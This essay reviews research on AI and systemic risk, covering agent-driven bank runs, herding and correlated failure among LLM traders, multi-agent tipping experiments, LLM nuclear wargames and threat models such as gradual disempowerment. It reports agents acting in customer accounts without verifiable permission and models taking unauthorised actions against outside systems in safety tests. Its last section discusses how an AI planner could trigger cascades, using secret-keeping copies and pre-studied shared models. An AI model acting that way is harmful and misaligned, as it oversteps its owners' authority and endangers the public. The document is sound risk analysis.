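By 2026 regulators had begun to worry about software that could move money without waiting for its owner. On 16 November Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who no longer held the supervision post, gave a speech in Milan titled *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his fourth in a year on AI alone.

One of the two dangers he described is herding. As EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) summarises it, traders who rely on a few AI models with overlapping training data might all respond to the same news in much the same way, and a single flaw or set of manipulated inputs could mislead many of them at once. Barr had already warned about herding in February 2025. According to Fitzgerald (2025), in *Top Fed official says AI’s short-term potential is overhyped*, he thought agents told to maximise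 profit might even converge on coordinated market manipulation.

The other danger is a faster bank run. An agent that looks after a customer's savings could notice a better interest rate, or signs of trouble at the bank, and transfer the money at once. *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (Hong Kong Economic Journal, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve official's warning that this could compress a run into minutes. In 2023 officials had a weekend to arrange the guarantee, while the main system for large payments was mostly closed. A run that lasted minutes would leave them no time to meet. Nor can a bank pause withdrawals the way an exchange halts trading, because regulators would normally treat a bank that stopped paying its depositors as failed.

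Deposit insurance would help with only part of this problem, because it would not stop agents from moving deposits to banks that pay higher interest. If many agents moved deposits at once, a sound bank could lose a lot of insured money. It would then have to raise its own rates or borrow, and the central bank would need to lend very quickly.

Most of this is a forecast. Barr said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously. But he reported that large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission. Those agents may have been doing what their owners wanted, but the banks could not check. Barr called for technical limits on what agents can do and for a requirement that they obtain explicit consent for particular actions. The consent requirement would also slow down a run, because a person would again have to approve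 a transfer after a warning sign appeared.

Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a risk to the financial system. They were thinking of cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slowed, so we can learn little from the figure about agents and bank runs. Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, similarly warned about a fall in share prices, saying that investors might pull out of funds that hold AI companies and force the funds to sell. AI systems would not be spreading the cascade in that case.

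In October several experts told American Banker, a trade newspaper, that agent-driven bank runs were possible but unlikely (Crosman, 2026, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*). The article explains that an agent such as Meta's Muse would face technical hurdles in moving everyone's deposits, and that most depositors are slow to move their money. Many people have, for decades, left savings in accounts that pay almost nothing. But an agent is useful largely because it does what its owner never gets round to doing, so inertia may protect banks only until people trust agents with their savings.

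The bank runs of 2023 suggest that if agents do make runs faster, they may do so first in company treasuries rather than in households. One company with $50 million in the bank can withdraw as much as 5,000 households with $10,000 each, and most of the company's money is uninsured. Companies also employ people to manage their cash, and these people are less likely than households to leave it where it is out of inertia.

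How agents are set up probably matters more than how clever they are. Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the danger depends on how much the agents differ from each other, how directly their decisions turn into trades, and how well supervisors can see what they are doing. He expects agents to work mostly under human supervision in the near term. His framework is largely theoretical, and the paper's small empirical study does not test these claims about risk. Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2025 that generative AI in trading could make markets more or less stable. For example, agents that bought when others panicked would have shortened the flash crash.

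The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up to watch for financial risks that cross borders, was more worried about cyberattacks. In a letter published on 31 August 2026, its chair, Andrew Bailey, called cyber risk from advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Bailey asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once or in shared technology. The financial system relies on a small number of such suppliers, so a successful attack on one could resemble the CrowdStrike failure. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, which an attacker would not do.

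As of early December 2026, there was no known case of AI agents spreading a disruption from one institution to another. The nearest incidents came from safety tests. Martin mentions evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which advanced models took unauthorised action against outside computer systems. These are evidence that an agent can affect organisations its operators never meant it to touch, but other agents and institutions did not pass the harm on. Martin also reports that software companies were issuing many more security fixes, but that attackers had not yet exploited the newly disclosed flaws on a large scale.

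### Shocks larger than the safeguards

All these disruptions ended within weeks, most of them within a day. They are good evidence that the safeguards can cope with shocks of that size, but we can infer little from them about how large a shock would make the safeguards fail. Similarly, in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, densely linked banks show no sign of their limit until a loss exceeds it.

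In each case, help also came from something that was still working. The Federal Reserve could lend, the French grid could supply power, and CrowdStrike's engineers could write a correction. A larger shock might disable these sources of help too. How much help is available also depends on the type of institution. A central bank can create as much of its own currency as a panic requires, but nobody can build spare generators or train technicians at short notice.

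Stress tests are meant to explore conditions that banks have not yet experienced. Usually, a regulator describes a recession and each bank calculates its losses. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so quickly that, under the rules at the time, it would not have faced the Federal Reserve's test until 2024. After the bank failed in 2023, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the tests should include several scenarios and look for ways trouble could spread between banks.

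The Bank of England tried something closer to this in its system-wide exploratory scenario and published the results in November 2024. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms took part. The Bank described a severe market shock lasting ten working days and asked each firm what it would sell, whom it would ask for loans and whom it would refuse to lend to. It combined the answers to see how the firms' actions would affect the market, then asked the firms to respond again.

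The exercise revealed conflicts that no firm could have found alone. Some funds were counting on loans that their banks did not intend to make, and so many firms planned to sell corporate bonds that the market for them might have stopped functioning. The market for British government bonds kept functioning, partly because pension funds had built larger reserves after a crisis in 2022. In December 2025 the Bank began a second exercise, on private equity and private lending.

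Even so, the professionals in the first exercise rehearsed only one kind of financial shock, and they had time to think. They reported what they would do, but they might act differently in a real panic with their own jobs at risk. The scenario covered financial markets, so it did not test how households would behave if they could not pay for food, or whether firms could trade with their computers down. It also did not include an opponent who could watch the response and adapt.

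The British government's *National Risk Register* for 2026 describes a shock that would be much harder to contain. Martin reports that in its worst case, a sophisticated cyberattack overwrites the data on hard drives in the financial infrastructure, and restoring the systems could take years. Large numbers of people might then stop trusting their account balances and withdraw their money. A government could promise to repay every depositor, as the American government did at two banks in March 2023, but it could keep that promise only if a reliable record of what each depositor was owed still existed. Bailey's letter therefore urges firms to make sure they can rebuild critical systems and data from bare machines.

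## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Experimenters can simulate a crisis such as a bank run in small groups, then repeat it with one thing changed to see whether the outcome differs, which is impossible with a real crisis. In recent years they have done this with groups of AI agents as well as people. The stakes are usually a few dollars or nothing, and most of these experiments leave out the officials who would try to contain a real crisis.

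### How large a minority has to be

According to the theory of **critical mass**, a committed minority can overturn a group's habits once it passes a certain size. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for that size in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people met in random pairs, looked at the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. People saw only their own partners' choices and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

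The experimenters then added people who kept using a new name whatever the others did. In five of the groups, these people made up less than 25 per cent of the members and failed every time to get the group to switch. By the end, only 6 per cent of the other members, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most of the other members switched every time. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

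A short calculation shows why the limit lies near a quarter. Suppose that people remember their last 12 partners, which roughly fits how the participants behaved, and use whichever name most of those partners used. Let C be the committed share of the group, s the share of all choices that go to the new name, and g(s) the chance that most of 12 random partners chose it, with ties counting as half. Then:

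s = C + (1 − C) × g(s)

If C is 20 per cent, the new name stalls at about 21 per cent of choices. A few people happen to meet many committed partners and switch, but they soon meet enough of the others to switch back. Once C passes about 24 per cent, the equation's only solution is one where almost everyone has switched. In the simulations by Centola and colleagues, the threshold for large populations was 24.3 per cent.

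In a country of 60 million, a trigger of one quarter would be 15 million people who never waver, and anyone with that many followers already leads a mass movement. It is much easier to make up a quarter of a small online forum, and Centola and colleagues point out that governments already use people who pose as ordinary members of online communities. The participants also had no reason to care which name they gave a face. People are more attached to a religion or a constitution, though in the model a bias towards the old habit raised the required share only slightly. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 per cent figure to hold everywhere.

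In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran much the same game with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each group usually had 24 copies of one model, which chose letters instead of names and had a record of their last few rounds. With all four models tested, the groups settled on a shared letter without central direction.

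The share of committed agents needed to overturn a shared letter varied widely between models. With Meta's Llama 3, 2 per cent could be enough, which is one agent in a group of 48. With the older Llama 2, it could take 67 per cent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one letter without any committed agents.

The reason was a preference that appeared only in groups. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose between Q and M almost evenly, so testing agents one at a time would have missed it. In a group, an agent's record of matches and mismatches led it to favour M by the third round, and most groups settled on M. A small minority could therefore move a group from Q to M, but moving one from M to Q took a much larger minority.

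Choosing a letter matters even less than choosing a name for a face, and these models date from 2023 and 2024. Still, the experiment suggests that a very small trigger could tip a population of identical agents towards something they already lean towards. As with other faults in a shared model, an attacker or the developer could look for such a leaning in advance by running copies of the model.

### Parallel worlds with different hits

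*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the Music Lab, an online experiment in which 14,341 people listened to songs from a set of 48 by unknown bands and downloaded the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The site divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

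Each world started with the same songs, no downloads and similar people, yet the worlds produced different hits. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who saw no download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. When the site made popularity more prominent, the hits became bigger and harder to predict.

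This bears on the claim that one actor could cause a catastrophe with a single strategy. A planner who knew exactly what independent listeners thought of all 48 songs could have ruled out the worst ones but could not have named the hit in advance, because that depended on what a few early visitors happened to download. More research on the audience would not have helped much, since all eight worlds had the same kind of audience. A planner who wants a particular cascade in a real society also has only one world to work with, and has to act before the early chance events have happened.

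Unpredictability is less of a problem for someone who would accept any of several cascades. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, 40 independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. Record companies rely on this when they release many records. Someone trying to wreck a country would find this harder, because failed attempts attract attention and officials learn from them.

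A planner might also try to rig the early results. In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), the site showed some of them a false ranking that reversed the real one. Most songs kept their false positions because people downloaded the ones that looked popular. But the very best songs climbed back over time, and people who saw the false ranking downloaded fewer songs overall. Share prices also recovered, but much faster, after the false tweet about the White House in 2013.

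Cascades are easier to predict once they are under way. In *Can Cascades Be Predicted?* (2014), Justin Cheng and colleagues studied photographs reshared on Facebook. After a photograph's first five reshares, their program was right about 80 per cent of the time on whether the number would roughly double, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predicting a cascade's size before anyone has shared the post is harder. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues tried this with a very large set of Twitter posts. Their best model explained less than half of the variation in size, and most of its success came from data on how far the same person's earlier posts had spread.

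So an actor with a large following has better odds than a stranger, but still can't count on a particular result. Officials responding to the cascade also have an advantage, because they can watch the first few steps before deciding what to do. That advantage would shrink if AI agents could complete a bank run in minutes.

### AI traders in a herding game

Many regulators worry that AI traders will copy each other. Hansen and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve system, tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) by replaying a game that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals.

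In the game, an asset starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time and can see what earlier traders did. Before seeing the hint, the trader says what they would do if it were good and what they would do if it were bad. Traders who would buy in both cases, or sell in both cases, are ignoring their own information. In one version of the game, following the hint always pays best. In the other, the price reacts slowly to trades, so following the crowd can pay better.

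Hansen and Lee ran the experiment with four language models instead of professionals. The table gives results from their June 2026 update for the version in which following the crowd can be profitable. The last column gives the results when the models received extra guidance on making the most profitable decision.

| Decision | Professionals | AI models | AI models with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
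| Follow the hint either way | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Follow one hint and not trade on the other | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Make the same trade whatever the hint | 12% | 0% | 59% |

In the version where following the hint is always advantageous, the models followed it 61 per cent of the time on average and the professionals 46 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 37 to 98 per cent.

The models' written reasoning is less reassuring than their results without guidance, which at first sight suggest that AI traders would make markets calmer. In one round, four of the six earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price stood at about 62. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the hint to calculate that the asset was worth 70 with a good hint and 30 with a bad one. It avoided herding because it overlooked what the other traders' trades revealed. Given their purchases, the correct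 values were 96 and 83, so buying was the better choice with either hint.

A bank that traded with such a model would have a strong reason to correct that mistake, probably with guidance like Hansen and Lee's. With the guidance, the models' average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0, and when they ignored the hint, they usually followed the crowd. They herded only when it was profitable, but even profitable herding can push prices too far or too fast. The game did not test Nagaraj and Lee's conjecture that agents herd more under stress.

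The models also behaved like people in some ways. When green meant a good hint and red a bad one, they followed their hints 99 per cent of the time. When the experimenters swapped the colours, they followed them 51 per cent of the time and did the opposite of what the hints implied in a quarter of decisions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, cites another experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions. Nobody has tested which behaviour would prevail in a live market.

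### Agents that fail together without copying

Two agents can make the same mistake at the same time without observing each other. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading situations. They subtracted from each decision the part that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remainders were more similar among more capable models, whether or not the models came from the same company.

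Like the shared shocks in Nagaraj and Lee's model, shared habits don't cancel out in a large market. If each of N agents has leftover variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, while the second stays the same. On the figures from Ross and colleagues, adding more models would reduce the variance from 0.021 towards 0.010, but not below it. The link with capability is less certain because it rests on 21 pairs of models that are not independent, since each model belongs to six of them.

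Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which copies of one model replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value. In another run, the experimenters gave every trader eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

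The experiment's conditions strongly favoured the misinformation, because the comments were unanimous and told the agents how to adjust their estimates, and the agents had no independent source to check. Even so, the experiment shows how a population that steadies a market in normal times can destabilise it when everyone relies on one bad source.

A bank run can happen without false information. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), 15 AI depositors shared one bank for 12 rounds. They could see the bank's overall position one round late but could not talk to each other. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal left less for everyone else. The bank would have survived if the depositors had kept their money in it. Across five runs with each of seven models, it failed 77 per cent of the time.

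That figure is weak evidence about real banks, because Fu and colleagues deliberately chose settings near the tipping point and did not compare the agents with people. The differences between models are more useful. The bank failed every time with four of the models and survived every time with DeepSeek's, so a warning about "AI depositors" in general would be misleading. Each run of the experiment also used copies of a single model, and a mixture might behave differently.

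The failure rate fell to 26 per cent when depositors could form coalitions whose members promised not to withdraw without notice. Paying depositors to stay worked less well, with a failure rate of 46 per cent, partly because the payments added to what the bank owed. Coalitions also affected depositors who had not joined, who put their chance of withdrawing at around 20 per cent, compared with up to 53 per cent when nobody could make promises. The software enforced these promises, which made them stronger than most people can offer, but deposit insurance has a similar effect on real depositors.

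These results don't contradict Hansen and Lee's, because the rewards are different. The traders in Hansen and Lee's study could do well while ignoring the crowd, but a depositor who ignores a run loses money, so even an agent with no tendency to imitate others may withdraw.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studied the opposite incentive, in a game where the less popular of two sides wins. One copy of a strong Google model among 11 players seemed to have a small advantage over a weaker model. Two or three copies had no advantage, and six did worse than the weaker players because they crowded onto the same side. This was a small, noisy pilot, but investors would face the same problem if they all bought the best model and tried to leave a falling market before everyone else.

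### Changing minds and moving deposits

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025), reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion so far. The researchers tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants talked with a model that was trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement with a statement. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group.

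Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive version shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who were initially opposed. More than a third of the effect of ordinary conversations remained a month later. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

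Those are large effects for a short conversation. But the participants had agreed to have it, whereas a real campaign has to get people's attention first and then compete with friends, newspapers and rival chatbots. The experiment also measured only opinions, not votes, protests or whether other people reacted in turn.

A British survey in February 2025 tried to link AI-made falsehoods to a bank run. Say No to Disinfo, a research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm, showed about 500 people AI-generated stories and memes falsely suggesting that their bank was in trouble. A third said they would be "extremely likely" to move their money, and another 27 per cent "somewhat likely". Both organisations work on countering disinformation, so they benefit when people take it seriously.

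Saying in a survey that you are likely to move your money takes less effort than moving it. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in 2006 and found that changes in intention produced changes in behaviour only about half as large, measured in standard deviations. Many of those experiments concerned things like exercise, so the ratio may not hold for bank accounts. If one in ten of the people who said they were likely to move their money did so, the bank would face withdrawals by 6 per cent of its customers instead of 61 per cent. It could probably survive that, unless other customers saw the withdrawals and took fright. The survey did not measure that second reaction, which determines whether a rumour becomes a run. The respondents also had time to look at each fake, but did not see the bank deny it.

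Experimenters can't ethically spread false rumours about a real bank. The closest British case to such an experiment is Metro Bank in May 2019, when false WhatsApp messages led customers to queue at some London branches to empty their safe-deposit boxes. The rumour had more effect because Metro Bank had admitted a serious accounting error that January, but the queues stayed local and the bank survived. Researchers who studied Twitter and Silicon Valley Bank also found that the damage fell mainly on banks that were already weak.

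### Simulated nuclear crises

In July 1914, a few leaders working to deadlines turned a regional quarrel into a world war. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examined how language models behave in a comparable position. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

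On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Occasionally the software replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and notified only the side that had made the choice.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Neither side chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike by one side, the other became less aggressive only a quarter of the time.

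Three choices ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war. The other side could not tell that the escalation was accidental. Real crises carry the same danger, because a commander who sees a missile launch may have only minutes to guess whether it was intentional.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its games. But the deadlines came with different stories about what was at stake, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. The model might have passed as cautious in a safety test that gave it unlimited time.

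The scenarios pushed the players towards conflict. Some included a warning to a leader that the opportunity might not come again, one of the two leaders had a risk-taking personality, and every game had a winner and a loser. The games were simulations that put no real city at risk. No group of people played the same game, so we can't conclude from the 95 per cent figure that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and notes that nobody proposes letting language models decide on nuclear war. A more likely danger is an AI adviser that never suggests a concession to a leader who is short of time. All three companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

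### Small triggers and reliable triggers

In the face-naming game, the result was highly predictable once the experimenters knew the size of the committed minority, but nobody could have predicted the hit in the Music Lab. The game was more predictable because its minority was large and never gave up, while each song's fate depended on a handful of early downloads. No trigger in these experiments with people was both small and reliable, and anyone hoping to bring down a society with a single strategy would need one that was.

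AI agents may be the exception. One agent in 48 overturned a shared letter, and one false message sent a whole market of AI traders in the wrong direction. An attacker might be able to repeat such results, because the agents were copies that the attacker could study beforehand. But changing the model or the rules often removed the problem, and the people who run these systems can make such changes in advance.

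The experiments with AI agents consistently show that testing a single agent is a poor guide to what a group will do. Their results differ on whether groups of agents are more stable than groups of people, mostly because of the rules of the games. Only Hansen and Lee compared AI agents directly with people doing the same task. None of the experiments put people and AI agents together in one bank or market, although that is the most likely arrangement in real institutions.

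## Threat models and expert judgement about AI as the cause

Researchers who ask whether AI could ruin a civilisation through its institutions have relied mostly on argument, because no experiment can put a whole country at risk or run for decades. In most of the threat models they have published since 2024, nobody plans the catastrophe.

### Many small disruptions and a final shock

Writers on existential risk from AI have usually imagined one decisive event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this with her accumulative hypothesis. On this view, AI causes many smaller disruptions over years, and they spread between the economy, politics and the military. They wear down society's resilience until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

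Her "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots break out. Distrust hampers efforts to restore order, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

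The scenario illustrates the hypothesis poorly, because an attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, not a modest shock. The scenario also begins with a weapon. A better illustration would put a trigger as small as the Stanlow picket into the same fragile world and explain why nobody could contain the result.

The hypothesis also requires damage to build up faster than people repair it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society has 100 points of resilience and each disruption removes five. If people restore four points before the next disruption, the society will have almost nothing left after about 95 disruptions, but if they restore all five, it can carry on indefinitely. Some disruptions leave a society stronger, as when the British government trained soldiers to drive tankers after September 2000. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries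 but does not estimate the rate of damage or repair. She also leaves open how to model the feedback and which warning signs would show that a society was close to its limit.

She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that the modern world is much more tightly connected. Her example is Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread worldwide, but most economies were growing again within a year or two, so it does little to show that the loss would be permanent.

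Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and that separate bodies should monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. This monitoring could help prevent an accidental collapse. But if regulators struggle to follow the effects, an attacker would too.

### Harms that make each other worse

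A **polycrisis** is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides the case for one into three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause harm in several distinct ways.
- INTERACTION: these harms will be much worse together than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: the combined harm will cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

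Bales assumes that in the coming decades no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. His example of an agent with unlimited ambitions is the imaginary "paperclip maximiser", which conquers the world to obtain material for paperclips. The assumptions describe only the starting conditions, so the crisis could later overturn them. But they exclude from the start the kind of AI that would be best able to plan a cascade.

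HARMS has the most support. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he described language models' cyber abilities as rudimentary. His case about cyberattacks is much stronger now that models such as OpenAI's Astra exist.

For INTERACTION, he argues that some harms make society less able to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities may notice less of the harm and so have less reason to act. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what has gone wrong.

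INTERACTION requires that harms cause more loss together than the sum of what each would cause alone. Correlation isn't enough to produce this extra loss. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that expected losses add up even when the events behind them are correlated. Suppose that two kinds of disruption each have a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year and each causes a loss of 10. The average loss is 2 a year, whether they are independent or always happen together. If each one also prevents people from repairing the other, which adds 100 to the loss whenever both happen, the average becomes 3 if they are independent and 12 if they always coincide. Bales gives good reasons to expect an extra loss, but he doesn't estimate its size.

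Catastrophe could come about in three ways. A small group might use surveillance and automated armies to keep power permanently. People might hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could steer society any longer. Or an AI might seize control of a society too weak to resist. Bales calls all three speculative. They also differ from institutional collapse, because a permanent dictatorship would have very strong institutions.

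He compares his approach to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, and aims to show only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He therefore concentrates on bad effects, though his footnotes mention several good ones. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and AI might make governments more capable. Concentrating on bad effects is a reasonable way to explore the worst cases, but it can't show how likely they are.

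### Loss of influence without a crisis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden event or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn less, and businesses would have less reason to provide what those workers want.

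Competition would push firms to let AI make more decisions, because a firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. The successful firms could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people with AI. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

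In the milder version of this future, people remain well off but have little say over how the economy develops. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the cruellest past regimes relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. They think AI could remove that limit.

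Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for most human work, and people lose their influence before they use it to protect themselves. Voters could tax AI profits and share out the money, or own part of the companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such measures might keep people prosperous, but expect people to lose influence anyway. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the loss would be permanent, since an arrangement that lasts for fifty years may still be reversible. Evidence about bank runs and riots has little bearing on the argument, because the process it describes has no triggering event.

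The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes a mechanism that could work slowly or fast. A **disempowerment spiral** is a feedback loop in which a threat weakens the ability to respond to it. For instance, a criminal gang taking over a city intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, so each gain makes the next one easier. The essay distinguishes three capacities that a threat may damage: understanding a problem, acting on it, and working together.

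It also argues that the point of no return comes well before the victim is powerless, which a small invented model can show. Let T be the percentage of a city that a gang controls. Each year the gang would expand by a fifth, but the city takes back an amount equal to a tenth of the share it still holds:

T next year = 1.2T − 0.1(100 − T) = 1.3T − 10

The tipping point is 33.3 per cent. A gang that starts with 30 per cent disappears within nine years, while one that starts with 36 per cent controls everything within 13 years, even though the city began with almost two-thirds. If outsiders took back another two percentage points each year, the tipping point would rise to 40 per cent and the city would defeat the gang that started with 36 per cent. Albania had this kind of outside help in 1997.

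The essay suggests that most existential risks would involve such a spiral, but admits to lacking "a tight argument" for this. It suggests that the best counterargument may be that humanity doesn't have enough control over some dangers to begin with. A spiral is also easy to find in hindsight, since almost anyone who loses a struggle becomes less able to fight along the way. Predicting one would require measuring both the threat and the response before the tipping point. Still, the essay's advice to deal with problems early, while doing so takes little effort, makes sense even without those measurements.

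### From breakdown to permanent loss

In an analysis published in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki set out a path with five stages: an AI-related failure, its spread, failed attempts to stop it, a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and a failure to recover. Of the links between these stages, they write, "Each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument". They accept that network models and studies of accidents can show how failures spread, but not that such work shows humanity could never recover.

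The last step in the chain, to permanent loss, is the hardest to establish. A society that has not recovered after 20 years might still recover after 50, so a long delay does not prove that the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that it is permanent has to explain what removed every realistic path to recovery.

They also separate two kinds of risk. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe and E a permanent loss, which could be extinction, an irreversible collapse or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Then:

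P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E without C)

The four-link product for a societal chain reaction belongs to the first term. Gradual disempowerment belongs to the second, because it can happen without a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent, that 5 per cent of catastrophes lead to permanent loss, and that the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe is 1 per cent. The total risk of permanent loss is then 1.1 per cent, and catastrophes account for 0.1 percentage points of it. Preventing every cascade would leave ten-elevenths of the risk in place.

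Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these probabilities, and they provide little new evidence for the arrows. Their method is useful for finding gaps in other people's arguments, but such gaps do not make the danger unlikely. Nobody can observe humanity failing to recover from something that has never happened, so anyone who insisted on direct evidence for the last arrow would have to reject every warning of permanent loss, including any correct ones.

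### The case for a superior planner

None of these threat models requires a planner, but Sienicki and Sienicki come close to the idea of a single strategy. They write that one action could start a chain of failures in a sufficiently vulnerable system, and that the failures could then continue without an AI directing them. Switching off the AI would not stop such a cascade. They add that anyone who claims this could happen must specify the action, how the harm would spread, and which barriers would have to fail.

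An AI might do better than human planners partly because it could study much more of society. The people who designed the 2022 financial sanctions on Russia knew a great deal about its reserves but misjudged how its government would respond. An AI could compare a government's laws, statements and past decisions with the records of hundreds of other crises. It might also learn more about private opinion than pollsters can. Bales cites research in which AI systems inferred facts about people's mental health from their social media posts.

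An AI planner could also act through many copies at once. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to train, while anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system, which then works without tiring. Copies might keep a secret better than people. If each member of a conspiracy of 100 people has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. Copies of a model with the same aim might never come into conflict. But a test that exposes one copy would probably expose the others, so the planner would face one large risk of discovery instead of many small ones.

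Finally, an AI might exploit correlated behaviour among institutions. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns in its foreword that companies and public authorities rely heavily on a small number of outside providers. If many institutions ran their agents on the same model, the AI could study a copy of it in advance.

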